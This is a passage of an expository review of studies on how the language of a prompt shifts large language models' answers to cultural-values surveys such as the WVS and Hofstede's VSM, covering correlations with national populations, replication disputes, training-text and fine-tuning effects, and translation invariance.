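The fullest test of translated surveys is Rigouts Terryn and Bulté's own experiment (2026), the final version of which appeared in *Computational Linguistics* in July 2026. They used all 24 questions of the VSM and 39 from the WVS, and paired each of eleven languages with one country: Arabic with Egypt, Portuguese with Brazil, Hindi with India, Farsi with Iran, English with the United States, Chinese with China, Dutch with the Netherlands, German with Germany, Japanese with Japan, Russian with Russia, and Turkish with Turkey. Most of the questions had official translations. Native speakers corrected machine translations of the remaining questions and the accompanying instructions.

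Each question went to the models in four forms:

- in the local language, with no stated perspective
- in the local language, with a request to reply from the perspective of a human
- in the local language, with a country cue, meaning words that name a country (for instance, "reply from the perspective of a Dutch person")
- in English, with the same country cue

The ten models included DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen from China, Mistral Large from Europe, and American models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Each prompt ran twelve times, ten at temperature 1 and two at temperature 0, for a total of 332,640 answers. Half the runs used an empty system prompt, and the other half used "you are a helpful assistant".

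Rigouts Terryn and Bulté had to drop the first form of the prompt, which stated no perspective, from their analysis of values because the models switched between answering as a person and answering as a machine. Asked how important leisure is, GPT-4 sometimes chose "very important" and sometimes "not at all important", explaining in the second case that an AI needs no leisure time, so an average of its answers would not represent anyone's values. If a model speaks as an AI more often in one language than in another, the switching could also be mistaken for an effect of language on its values. The models' willingness to answer did vary with the language. Even when the prompt asked for a human perspective, GPT-4 gave a usable reply 91% of the time in English and 36% in Farsi. According to Rigouts Terryn and Bulté, most earlier studies used prompts without a stated perspective. Tao and colleagues,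 however, told the models to answer as an average human being.

The answers to the request for a human perspective are therefore the closest to default answers. English is one of the eleven languages, so these answers also include an English default to compare with the others. The table gives the correlation between the models' answers and those of people in each country, over 23 WVS questions on which countries differ enough to make the comparison worthwhile. A value of 1 means that the model's ratings rise and fall with the population's, and 0 means no relation. All figures are averages over the ten models.

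| Country | English, no cue | Local language, no cue | Local language with cue | English with cue | Dutch respondents, for comparison (local language, no cue) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Brazil | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| China | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.78 |
| Germany | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| India | −0.03 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
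| Iran | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Japan | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Netherlands | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Russia | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| Turkey | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| United States | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.81 |

Changing the language of the survey shifts the models' answers but does not remove their cultural bias. Moving from English to Arabic raised the correlation with Egyptians' answers from 0.09 to 0.26 and lowered the correlation with Dutch answers from 0.81 to 0.59, which narrowed the gap between the two. The gap also narrowed in Hindi, Turkish, Farsi and Chinese. In all eleven languages, however, the models' answers correlated more strongly with those of Germans, Americans, the Dutch and the Japanese than with those of any of the other seven populations. Prompts in Russian produced answers slightly less like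 those of Russians than prompts in English did.

Japanese respondents answer these questions much as Germans and Americans do, and all four countries in this group are on the secular and self-expression sides of the Inglehart-Welzel map. The lean is therefore towards rich and secular societies, which the label "Western" describes only loosely. The amount of training in a language does not fully explain this lean. Meta's Llama model officially supports Hindi and Portuguese but neither Dutch nor Japanese, yet its answers were much closer to those of the Dutch and the Japanese than to those of Indians and Brazilians.

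### Why naming the country helps more than using its language

Averaged over the eleven countries, the correlation with the target population was 0.47 with the local language alone, 0.57 with the local language and the cue, and 0.55 with the cue in English. So the language of the prompt made little difference on average once the prompt named the country. For comparison with that 0.02 difference, the two American figures with a cue, which come from running what is in effect the same English prompt twice, differ by 0.01.

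Rigouts Terryn and Bulté also checked, for each question, whether the model's answers rose and fell from country to country as people's answers do. On the WVS questions, the average correlation was 0.23 with the local language alone, 0.38 with the local language and the cue, and 0.44 with the cue in English. On the six VSM dimensions, the averages were 0.10, 0.28 and 0.53, in the same order. By this measure, adding the local language to the cue made the result worse. With only eleven countries, a single correlation has to reach about 0.6 before it is unlikely to be due to chance, so the figures for individual questions are weak evidence. The order of the three averages is more convincing because it held in both surveys and was much the same from model to model.

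Prompting in the local language failed even though it changed the models' answers. Changing the language spread the answers about as widely as changing the country in an English prompt did, and more widely on the VSM, but most of that variation had little to do with how the countries differ. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté suspect that models store comparative knowledge about cultures mainly in a form that is easiest to access with English prompts. Their experiment is consistent with this idea but does not test it directly.

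Religion is an exception, because the language alone carried a good deal of information on this question. On a scale from 1 (religion is very important in life) to 4 (not at all important), the models averaged 1.89 in Arabic and 3.43 in Chinese, while people averaged 1.03 in Egypt and 3.25 in China. Individual models could still reverse the order, as DeepSeek-V3 did by rating religion at 3.5 in Arabic and 3.0 in Chinese. The models also did well on the questions about casual sex and sex before marriage. Countries differ a great deal on all three questions, and large differences are easier to reproduce than small ones.

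A country cue can also shift a model's answers toward the wrong country. When English prompts asked for an Arab perspective, the models' answers moved away from their usual group of four countries, but they correlated better with the answers of Iranians (0.67) and Turks (0.62) than with those of Egyptians (0.48). The models' answers seem to reflect a religious, conservative society in general, and Egypt only vaguely. In Egypt, the survey omitted several questions on sexual behaviour, which may have contributed to this result.

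Correlations can make a model look better adapted than it is, because they ignore the level of the answers. A model that rated everything three points too high would still correlate perfectly. On whether homosexuality is justifiable, from 1 (never) to 10 (always), the models averaged 7.9 across all prompts targeting Turkey, while Turks averaged 2.1. For Iran the figures were 7.8 and 1.6. On ten such moral questions, the difference between the most and the least permissive country was usually two to four times as large among people as in the models' answers. The models correctly rated Turks as less permissive than the Dutch, but understated the difference. On some questions, their answers don't match any country in the sample very well. About 98% of their answers put protecting the environment ahead of economic growth, whereas most respondents in the United States, Japan, Russia and Egypt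 chose growth.

Sampling noise cannot account for these results, because on average 87% of the answers to a repeated prompt were identical to the most common one. But each form of the prompt had only one version per language, so the experiment doesn't measure how much rephrasing would have changed the answers. Some of what looks like an effect of Arabic may come from the wording of one Arabic sentence, especially since a few of the official translations differ in meaning from the English. This weakens conclusions about any single language but hardly affects the main result, because there is no reason to expect translation errors to favour the same four countries eleven times.

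### Danish, Dutch and Portuguese

Jonathan Rystrøm, Hannah Rose Kirk and Scott Hale chose Danish and Dutch for *Multilingual != Multicultural* because each is used mainly in one country. They also included English, as well as Portuguese, which Portugal and Brazil share despite their different values. Danish prompts should bring out Danish values if a model's values come from the text it is first trained on, and American values if they come from the later stage of training, when developers adjust the model mostly with English examples.

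The researchers asked each model to imagine surveying, say, ten random people on a topic and to write down their replies, rather than give its own opinion. They never named a country. A second model labelled each imagined reply as for or against, which gave the share in favour. The researchers then ranked the topics by this share and compared the ranking with those from the American data and from countries where people speak the language. After removing faulty replies, they had between 111 and 299 for each combination of model and language. The six models were three sizes of Google's Gemma and three generations of OpenAI's models, up to GPT-4o.

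To find out whether the models favoured American values, they fitted a regression, which in simplified form is

alignment = baseline + effect of this model in this language + extra if the population is American

The baseline is the score that random answers would get. The term of interest is the last one, which is positive when the model matches Americans better than it matches people who speak the language of the prompt. In English, where the local population is that of the English-speaking countries combined, it was positive for all six models. It was positive for five models in Dutch, three in Danish and none in Portuguese.

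The lean towards the United States persisted in Dutch, about half the time in Danish, and not at all in Portuguese. Better language skills did not reliably remove it. More capable Gemma models gave answers closer to local values in every language. More capable OpenAI models did so only in English, and did worse in Dutch. The best predictor of alignment was how similar a model's replies were when it was asked about the same topic again. The best alignment scores were only about 0.4, while the human populations correlate with one another mostly at 0.7 to 0.95, so a typical foreign population's answers would be a better guide to Danish opinion than any of these models.

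The Portuguese result contradicts the table above, in which answers to Portuguese prompts correlated at 0.36 with Brazilians' answers and 0.73 with Americans'. The two studies used different questions, and Rystrøm and colleagues counted Portugal as well as Brazil. The most interesting difference is that one study had the model answer as a human being, while the other had it describe what other people would say. A model asked in Portuguese to make up ten respondents may well make them Brazilian, even if it would give the same secular, tolerant answers as in English when responding as an unspecified human. Neither study tests this explanation, but a comparison on newer models, described below, makes it more plausible.

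### English and Chinese in six models

Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, compared only the United States and China, but they included newer models and two from a Chinese developer. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) They gave the VSM to four OpenAI models and two versions of DeepSeek, in English and in simplified Chinese, with no cue, an American cue or a Chinese cue. Each model completed the questionnaire 20 times under each condition, at temperature 2, a very high setting meant to imitate the variety of a population. They then measured each model's distance from a country by adding up the differences between their scores on the six dimensions. The United States and China are 236 points apart on this measure.

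The table shows the results without any cue. The first column is the total change in each model's six scores between the two languages, regardless of direction.

| Model | Total movement, English to Chinese | Distance from US, English | Distance from US, Chinese | Distance from China, English | Distance from China, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 174 | 192 | 185 | 128 | 228 |
| GPT-4o | 139 | 87 | 137 | 216 | 186 |
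| GPT-4.1 | 204 | 155 | 183 | 240 | 89 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 77 | 99 | 223 | 213 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 93 | 69 | 120 | 299 | 234 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 120 | 76 | 145 | 245 | 196 |

GPT-5 was the most consistent, with answers that changed little between English and Chinese and stayed near those of the United States. GPT-4.1 is the clearest counterexample to a persistent lean, since its answers were nearer to the United States in English and far nearer to China in Chinese. GPT-4o and the two DeepSeek models fall in between. In Chinese, their answers changed a good deal and moved closer to China's, but remained closer to those of the United States. GPT-4 shifted the opposite way, with answers nearer to China in English and nearer to the United States in Chinese.

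Here too, GPT-4o's scores shifted by a total of 139 points but ended up only 30 points closer to China's.

For GPT-5, a Chinese cue made more difference than the language. With the cue in English, its answers were 164 points from China and 268 from the United States, which reversed its lean toward the United States but still left it far from Chinese answers. GPT-4o came within 115 points of China with the same prompt. Oddly, when a prompt in Chinese asked DeepSeek-V3 to answer as a Chinese person, its scores were 243 points from China and only 63 from the United States, the closest to American scores of all 36 combinations of model, language and cue.

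Such distances need caution because Hofstede's formulas contain a constant for each dimension, and Rigouts Terryn and Bulté point out that nobody has published the constants behind the countries' scores. They therefore refused to compare a model's absolute scores with a country's. Luther and Brown chose constants that centre their own results on a scale from 0 to 100. A different constant would shift every model's score on that dimension by the same amount and could change which country is nearer. This problem does not affect the first column of the table, because subtracting a model's English score from its Chinese score cancels the constants. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that GPT-4.1's answers change with the language, and that GPT-5's hardly do, than that either model is "American". Twenty questionnaires from one model are also no substitute for a sample of twenty people,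 even at a high temperature.

### Evidence that the local language does help

The strongest case for using the local language comes from Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*. They asked eight models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, 144 WVS questions and compared English with the local language for ten countries. The eight local languages were Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and Vietnamese. They chose only countries where the WVS had used a single language, so that the human answers came from speakers of that language.

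Each model had to estimate what share of answers each option would get, for example 31% for the first and 4% for the second. Liu and colleagues scored the estimate by how much of it would have to move, and how far along the scale, to match the human distribution. Suppose that 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of people choose options 1 to 4, and the model estimates 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. Matching the human distribution takes the equivalent of moving the model's whole distribution by one step. The largest possible move is three steps, so the alignment score is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. Unlike a correlation, this score penalises answers that are consistently too high or too low on the scale.

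The local language improved the score in more than 82% of 240 comparisons. The table gives the results for China and Germany.

| Models | Information about the country | China: English | China: Chinese | Germany: English | Germany: German |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight | None | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.841 | 0.861 |
| Average of eight | Country named | 0.836 | 0.859 | 0.861 | 0.877 |
| Average of eight | Country named, with five real answer distributions | 0.860 | 0.877 | 0.858 | 0.890 |
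| GPT-5 | None | 0.835 | 0.860 | 0.883 | 0.880 |
| GPT-5 | Country named | 0.895 | 0.898 | 0.913 | 0.913 |
| GPT-5 | Country named, with five real answer distributions | 0.900 | 0.904 | 0.898 | 0.922 |

On average, using the country's language and naming the country helped by about the same amount, and doing both helped more than either alone. This only partly contradicts Rigouts Terryn and Bulté's general finding. For China, they too found a better match with the cue in Chinese (0.53) than in English (0.43). The studies disagree about Germany, where the cue did slightly worse in German than in English in one study and better in the other. GPT-5's results are also closer to their finding than the average model's are. Naming the country raised its score for China by 0.06, and then switching to Chinese added only 0.003. For Germany, once the prompt named the country, switching to German added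 almost nothing, although it helped when the prompt also contained real German answers.

Switching to Chinese without naming China did raise scores, but only by 0.024 on average. For comparison, DeepSeek-R1's English scores for the United States (0.897) and Egypt (0.786), which are near the top and bottom of its list, differ by 0.11, roughly five times as much. The 82% figure overstates the number of independent successes because all eight models received the same translations. If the Chinese version of a question draws more typical answers, all eight models may improve together.

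These scores measure only the gap to the country whose language the models were using, so they are compatible with a persistent lean like the one GPT-4o showed on the VSM. Liu and colleagues also left Arabic and Burmese out of the language test, although Egypt and Myanmar were the two countries DeepSeek-R1 matched worst in English.

### Newer models and missing languages

*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, covers the newest models in these comparisons: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. It uses 101 questions based on the WVS and 13 pairs of language and country. For each pair, the researchers compared a prompt whose only clue to the country was its language with prompts that named the country in one of three ways: as the user's own, as that of a person the model should play,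 or as that of people whose answers the model should predict.

Naming the country often changed the answers substantially, even when the prompt was already in the local language. So for these newer models, writing in a language still does not have the same effect as naming the country. But the changes did not always bring the answers closer to those of the country's people. Three of the four models did best when asked to predict people's answers in the third person, while asking them to adapt to the user or play a role gave weaker or less stable results. This fits the guess that the models tested by Rystrøm and colleagues did better in Portuguese because they were describing other people. It is a drawback for users, because people who ask for advice want the model to take account of who they are, and few ask it to predict what their compatriots would say.

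The improvements were concentrated in religion, gender roles and the material side of work. Questions about trust in institutions and democracy remained difficult. Religion was also among the topics where language alone had helped most in the eleven-language experiment, so the newer models seem to share this strength with the older ones. The study collected 21,008 answers, exactly one for each combination of model, question, country and prompt type. With no repeats, it is better suited to comparing prompt types across many questions than to estimating one model's position for one country.

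Most of the languages in these experiments have very large amounts of text online, and even Danish, which has few speakers, has the support of a rich state. Evidence on languages with less support is scarcer and less encouraging. According to the review by Rigouts Terryn and Bulté, Kharchenko and colleagues (2024) tested five models with requests for advice based on Hofstede's dimensions, in languages tied to about 35 countries. They found a significant match with human scores only for GPT-4o, only on individualism and only in languages with plentiful training data. Agarwal and colleagues (2024) gave three models moral dilemmas in six languages and found the strongest biases in the languages with less data.

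Studies probably miss part of the problem because of how they select languages and models. Liu and colleagues included a language only if the models supported it. Rystrøm and colleagues left out Llama and Mistral models after preliminary tests, in some cases because the models replied in English regardless of the prompt's language. Both decisions make sense, since an English reply to a Danish question is little evidence of how the model answers in Danish. But the English reply is what a user writing in Danish gets, and the averages leave it out.

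## Whether language itself causes the shift

Translated surveys show that a model's answers often change with the language, but they don't show why, because changing the language changes several things at once. When a user switches from English to Chinese, the model draws on different parts of its training text, gets a clue about where the user may live, and receives a question that a translator has reworded. If the translation is responsible, the shift is specific to the questionnaire and may never appear in a conversation. If the model is inferring the user's nationality, the user can correct it in one sentence.

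### The case for cultural tendencies

The best-known argument that language brings out a culture in a model comes from Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, which appeared in Nature Human Behaviour. It runs roughly like this:

1. Models learn from text, and people express their culture in what they write.
2. Chinese and American people differ, on average, in how they relate to others and how they reason, so Chinese and English text should differ too.
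3. GPT and ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, answer the same psychological measures differently in the two languages, in the direction in which Chinese and American people differ.
4. So the models have cultural tendencies, which come from their training text, and the prompt language brings them out.

The researchers measured two constructs from cultural psychology. Social orientation is the extent to which people put their own goals ahead of their group's. People with an independent orientation, which is more common in the United States, value autonomy and self-expression, while those with an interdependent orientation, which is more common in China, value harmony and connection to others. Cognitive style is how people process information. Analytic thinkers consider an object apart from its context and rely on formal logic, while holistic thinkers give more weight to context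 and intuition. In an example from MIT Sloan's *Generative AI's hidden cultural tendencies* (2025), an analytic thinker might blame a colleague for a mistake, while a holistic thinker might blame the workload or unclear instructions.

Dolan (2026), in *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently*, describes the tasks. For social orientation, the models rated statements about loyalty to a group and chose between pairs of circles, from separate to almost fully overlapping, to show a person's closeness to family or colleagues. For cognitive style, they judged whether a person's behaviour came from character or from the situation. They also assessed valid but absurd arguments, such as that cigarettes are healthy because they come from plants and everything from plants is healthy, and estimated how likely change was, for example that two kindergarteners who fight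 would become lovers as adults.

Each model answered each measure 100 times in each language, with no memory of earlier answers. In Chinese, the models chose circles with more overlap, put more blame on circumstances, rejected absurd conclusions more often and rated change as more likely. The language also affected practical advice. When asked which slogan an insurance company should use, GPT tended to recommend "Your future, your peace of mind" in English and "Your family's future, your promise" in Chinese.

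### A replication that found little

Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of "cultural tendencies" in LLMs*, object that the original study used only 4 to 12 items per task and two models. They wrote 30 to 60 items for each of four experiments and tested eight newer models, four American (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4) and four Chinese (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3, ERNIE 4.5 and Qwen3-30B). The table shows how much higher the scores were in Chinese than in English, measured by Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Psychologists usually call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

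| Question to the model | Items | Average difference | Cohen's d | Models with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will this situation improve? (0 to 1) | 60 | 0.005 | 0.045 | DeepSeek, Qwen (higher in Chinese) |
| What caused this behaviour? (1 to 7) | 30 | 0.023 | 0.021 | Qwen (higher), GPT, ERNIE (lower) |
| Is this conclusion acceptable? (yes or no) | 30 | 0.000 | 0.000 | None |
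| How will this relationship develop? (1 to 7) | 30 | −0.004 | −0.004 | GPT (higher), Kimi (lower) |

Sun and Wang conclude that prompt language has a negligible effect. The averages across models support this, but only because effects in opposite directions cancel out. In the three experiments with rating scales, 7 of the 24 comparisons within a single model were significant, when about one would be expected by chance. Qwen's ratings of the causes of behaviour, for example, were 0.57 points higher in Chinese, a medium effect. Language therefore changed some models' answers, but not in a common direction, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that prompting in Chinese makes models answer in a more culturally Chinese way.

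The replication also differs from the original in ways that make a null result more likely. Lu and colleagues had not released their items, so Sun and Wang wrote new ones. Their first experiment was meant to replace the scales of loyalty to a group, but its sample item is about how likely two people in conflict are to get on better, which doesn't measure loyalty. They also required a reason for every rating. Their sample instructions told the model to assume nothing about cultural background and to choose the neutral rating if the scenario gave too little evidence. A model that follows these instructions has little opportunity to show a cultural tendency.

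In the experiment on the causes of behaviour, the prompts in both languages told the model to answer as an average Chinese person. But Lu and colleagues had found that this role makes a model's English answers resemble its Chinese ones, so their own theory predicts little difference between the languages here. The scoring may also have hidden an effect. Each scenario had four ratings, covering character and circumstances, and the published statistics are consistent with a test that pools all four. If Chinese prompts raised the ratings for circumstances and lowered those for character, the changes would cancel out unless the researchers reversed one set of scores first.

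However, Sun and Wang released their data and prompts, and their criticism of the original items is fair. Many of the established scales are public, so a model may have been trained on both the questions and articles about how Chinese and American people answer them. New items make such recall less likely.

Nature Human Behaviour declined to publish the critique, saying it neither clarified the original study nor fundamentally challenged it. Lu and colleagues don't appear to have replied in print. In comments to Dolan three months after the critique appeared, Lu and Zhang repeated their main claim but warned against generalising from the two models they had tested, GPT-4 and ERNIE 3.5.

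### Why the effect sizes are so different

Lu and Zhang told Dolan that their effects were medium to large by the standards of behavioural science. This conflicts less with Sun and Wang's figures than it seems to, because the two teams divide their effects by different standard deviations. Lu and colleagues ran the same measures repeatedly, so their standard deviation reflects how much a model's answers vary between runs, which is often very little. Sun and Wang's reflects variation between the scores of different items, which is much larger.

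Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, also used 100 runs per language. When asked how often one would ideally feel calm and similar pleasant states, the models averaged 4.93 in English and 4.72 in Chinese. This difference of 0.21 points gives an effect size (d) of 0.92, whereas GPT's difference of 0.18 points in Sun and Wang's experiment on the causes of behaviour gives a d of only 0.19. A large d across repeated runs shows that the difference is reliable for those items, but the difference may be small in points and may not appear with other items.

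Hu and colleagues tested GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5 on eight tasks, some with images. Their text task on the causes of behaviour supports Lu and colleagues, since ratings of collective causes were slightly higher in Chinese (3.05 against 2.93 on a seven-point scale). The picture task showed the opposite pattern. The models mentioned more objects in English (10.9 against 10.1), although people in East Asia tend to mention more background detail when they describe a scene.

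In another task, the models had to say which two of three things belong together, such as a seagull, the sky and a dog. East Asians more often pair things by relationship (seagull and sky), and Americans by category (seagull and dog). Averaged across models, the score for pairing by relationship was almost the same in Chinese (7.10) and English (7.04). But GPT-4o scored higher in Chinese (8.90) than in English (7.30), as Lu and colleagues would predict, while ERNIE scored lower in Chinese (5.30) than in English (6.78). The effect of language therefore depends on the model and the task, and averaging across models can hide it.

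*Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, when prompted in Chinese, two models generally scored higher on stigma against mental illness and were less sensitive to stigma when asked to detect it.

### Training text in each language

If Chinese text expresses different values from English text, a model may learn to express different values in each language. The clearest evidence that this can happen concerns politics. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Nature, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues searched CulturaX, an open collection of training text, for articles written or coordinated by the Chinese state. About 3.1 million Chinese documents matched, or 1.64%, roughly 41 times the share that comes from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24% for some search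 terms.

The researchers then tested the effect of such text directly by training Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta, further on state media. After only 6,400 documents, its answers to questions asked in Chinese about China's politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no effect. Its answers in other languages shifted too, most of all in languages with scripts similar to Chinese.

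Outsiders cannot repeat this experiment on commercial models, so Waight and colleagues asked those models the same political questions in Chinese and English. Human judges, who did not know which answer was which, rated the Chinese answer as more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 75.3% of comparisons. Osmonbekov (2026), in *'Multi-part case study on China's media' finds that AI models can't hallucinate*, reports figures for individual models from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude Opus. Across 37 countries, where the press was less free, models were also more favourable to the government in the country's main language than in English. This last result is a correlation, but together with the training experiment it is strong evidence that training text in one language can shift political answers in that language.

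It is weaker evidence about values. A state can publish millions of similar articles about its leaders, whereas attitudes to family, trust or religion are spread across novels, forums and advertisements, and conflict with one another. If models learned ordinary Chinese opinion from Chinese text as effectively as they learn official language, prompting them in Chinese should also make them better at predicting what Chinese people think. In *A Cross-Cultural Comparison of LLM-based Public Opinion Simulation* (2025), Chinese prompts improved predictions for most models on capitalism, and for Qwen2.5 and GPT-4o on individualism, but not consistently across topics.

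Further training can separate the effect of training text from other possible causes. A researcher could add Chinese text about family life to a model's training and keep the questions, translations and later fine-tuning the same. If the text causes the shift, the model's answers about family should shift further as more text is added, and most strongly in Chinese.

### Fine-tuning in English

Much of the text that developers use for fine-tuning is in English. This text may affect a model's values in every language or mainly in English, and these two possibilities would have opposite consequences.

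Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, compared models' responses to 239 statements from European voting guides in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. They kept the six of 15 models whose answers were reasonably stable under rewording. These six showed very few differences between languages, although they favoured environmental protection more in German, Spanish and Italian than in English. The similarity could mean that opinions carry over from one language to another, or that a model has separate opinions in each language that happen to agree. To find out which, the researchers fine-tuned two models towards more left-wing or right-wing views, using only English party manifestos. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The models' opinions shifted by almost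 the same amount in all five languages.

This result helps explain why a lean persists across languages, but it can't explain why answers differ between them, because a change that is equal in every language leaves the differences unchanged. Fine-tuning in English could create a difference only if its effect were weaker in some languages. If it were weaker in Arabic, for example, the Arabic answers would stay closer to the original model's. Weeber and colleagues tested only Western European languages, so they can't rule this out. They do cite a study in which fine-tuning in English to reduce social bias also reduced it in other languages, with no systematic difference between Western and non-Western ones.

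A model may give similar answers in Chinese and English even where speakers of the two languages differ. *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?* (2026) examined how people and models interpret words such as "this" and "that" from another person's point of view. In one condition, 86% of Chinese speakers chose the same reading, compared with 62.5% of English speakers. Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices hardly changed with the language. In four conditions, its rates in English and Chinese were 64% and 68%, 58% and 62%, 40% and 40%, and 38% and 44%. The researchers suspect that the model reasons in an English way even when it replies in Chinese, but similar answers alone can't show whether this comes from the first stage of training or from fine-tuning.

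Researchers can test whether fine-tuning causes the gap between languages by asking the same questions in both, before and after fine-tuning. A gap that appears only afterwards comes from fine-tuning. Any gap that exists beforehand must come from the pretraining text, the translation or the model's inference about the user.

### Language as a hint of nationality

A model might also treat a prompt in Chinese as a sign that the user is Chinese, and adapt its answers much as it would if the prompt named China. Lu and colleagues' data fit this explanation. When they added "You are an average person born and living in China" to the English prompts, the answers became more like those given in Chinese. *Prompt and Prejudice* (2026), a Princeton thesis, reports that a person's name also shifted models' answers on the Inglehart-Welzel map, though less reliably than naming a country did.

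But similar scores don't prove that a model reaches them in the same way. Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, put 600 questions about personal conflicts to eight models, either in one of twelve languages other than English or in English with an instruction to answer as a native speaker of that language. The answers differed in substance as well as in style. When the models had to choose a course of action, the native-speaker role made them more likely to favour confronting the other person and less likely to look for a less direct solution. The researchers translated the open-ended answers into English before analysing them, which may have altered the tone. Still, if a language only suggested a nationality, the two methods should have given much more similar results.

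Asseri and Asseri (2026), in *Calibrated to Whom?*, gave Hofstede's survey to JEV, a model that returns a probability for each answer option and writes no text. The model answered as matched Saudi and American characters, in English and Arabic. The gap between the Saudi and American answers was smaller in Arabic. The researchers then described the character in one language and asked the questions in the other. The gap shrank mainly when the questions were in Arabic, whatever the language of the description. If Arabic were only a hint of nationality, it should have narrowed the gap in either place. The result therefore suggests that the model handled the questions differently in Arabic, or that the translated questions differed in meaning.

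A researcher can test whether the model is guessing the user's nationality from the language by contradicting that hint. If a prompt in Arabic states that the user is a Finn who lives in Helsinki, the language is no longer much evidence of nationality. Any effect of guessing should then nearly disappear, while an effect of the training text or the translation should remain. *LLMs and Cultural Values* found that language added little on average once the prompt named a country, which is consistent with guessing. But those prompts paired each language with its own country, so the two clues never conflicted.

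### Translations that ask a different question

Survey researchers have long had the same problem with people. Before they compare two groups, they need measurement invariance, which means that a question measures the same thing in the same way in both. A simple model of an answer is

answer = a + b × attitude + noise

where a is the score that a person with an average attitude gives, and b is how strongly the answer reflects the attitude. Both depend on the wording. Group averages are comparable only if a and b are the same in both languages.

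The World Values Survey asks people to rate from 1 to 10 how justifiable casual sex is. "Casual" has no exact equivalent in many languages. Suppose, for illustration, that the German version asks about sex without a steady relationship, and the Arabic version about sex outside marriage. Someone who disapproves of one-night stands but not of unmarried couples would give the German question a low score and the Arabic one a high score. Someone who accepts sex between single people but not adultery might do the opposite. If the Arabic wording lowered ratings by 2 points on average, the Arabic average would be 2 points below the German one even if both groups had identical attitudes.

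Translation errors do occur. When GESIS, a German social science institute, tested the statement "War is the beginning of salvation" in several languages, a Turkish participant pointed out that the Turkish version referred to freedom instead of salvation.

To test for invariance, statisticians usually compare how answers to several questions on one topic are related to one another in different countries. If the relationships differ, people may understand the questions differently. *Non-invariance an overstated problem with misconceived causes* argues that there is often a simpler explanation. Where nearly everyone chooses 1 on a scale from 1 to 10, the answers vary too little to show much relationship with other answers, even if everyone understands the question. The same caution applies to language models, which often choose the end of a scale. Libovický also found that a model's answers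 can closely match people's on each question without being related to one another as people's are.

A translation error affects a model's shift between languages more than its distance from the local population. Suppose Jordanians and a model both answer the official Arabic version of a questionnaire. If the Arabic wording lowers every score by 2 points, the gap between the model and the Jordanians stays the same, but the model appears to have moved 2 points from its English position. If a researcher gives the model a new translation that the Jordanians never saw, the gap can also be wrong.

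*Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026) contains the best test of this cause, although its questions are about politics. The researchers gave five models the Political Compass, a set of 62 statements that places respondents on an economic and a social axis, in English, Spanish and French. They then repeated the test with independent machine translations, which worded 55 of the 62 Spanish statements differently from the official ones. In the original test, 13 shifts between languages were robust, meaning that they did not depend on a few statements. Twelve of these kept their direction and stayed robust in the repeat, so the official translations cannot fully explain the shifts.

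Rewording the statements had a larger effect. The researchers paraphrased them in all three languages by translating them into German and back. The table shows how far each model moved on the economic axis when the language changed from English to Spanish. Positive numbers mean a move to the right.

| Model | Official translation | Machine translation | Paraphrases in both languages |
|---|---|---|---|
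| GPT-3.5 | +2.13 | +2.66 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4o | −0.06 | −0.63 | −1.91 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.09 | +0.25 | −1.03 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.00 | +0.59 | −1.47 |
| Mistral Large | −1.72 | −1.19 | −1.56 |

Only Mistral Large was clearly further left in Spanish than in English with the official wording, but four of the five models were with the paraphrases. Much of this change probably comes from rewording the English statements, which on its own moved four models to the right by between 0.9 and 2.5 points. Levy Yeyati and colleagues could not detect this effect with the machine translations because they compared them all with the same English original. A study that tries several Arabic translations but only one English version would also miss the effect of the English wording.

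The result for French was more robust. GPT-3.5 was more authoritarian in French than in English by 4.2 points with the official wording, 3.5 with the machine translation and 3.8 with the paraphrases. A shift of that size across all three versions is hard to attribute to wording.

A simple check is to translate the foreign version literally back into English and give it to the model. In the invented example, the model would rate sex outside marriage in English. If its score drops as far as it did in Arabic, the translation accounts for the shift. If the score stays the same as for casual sex, something else caused the shift.

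### Why a language cannot stand for one country

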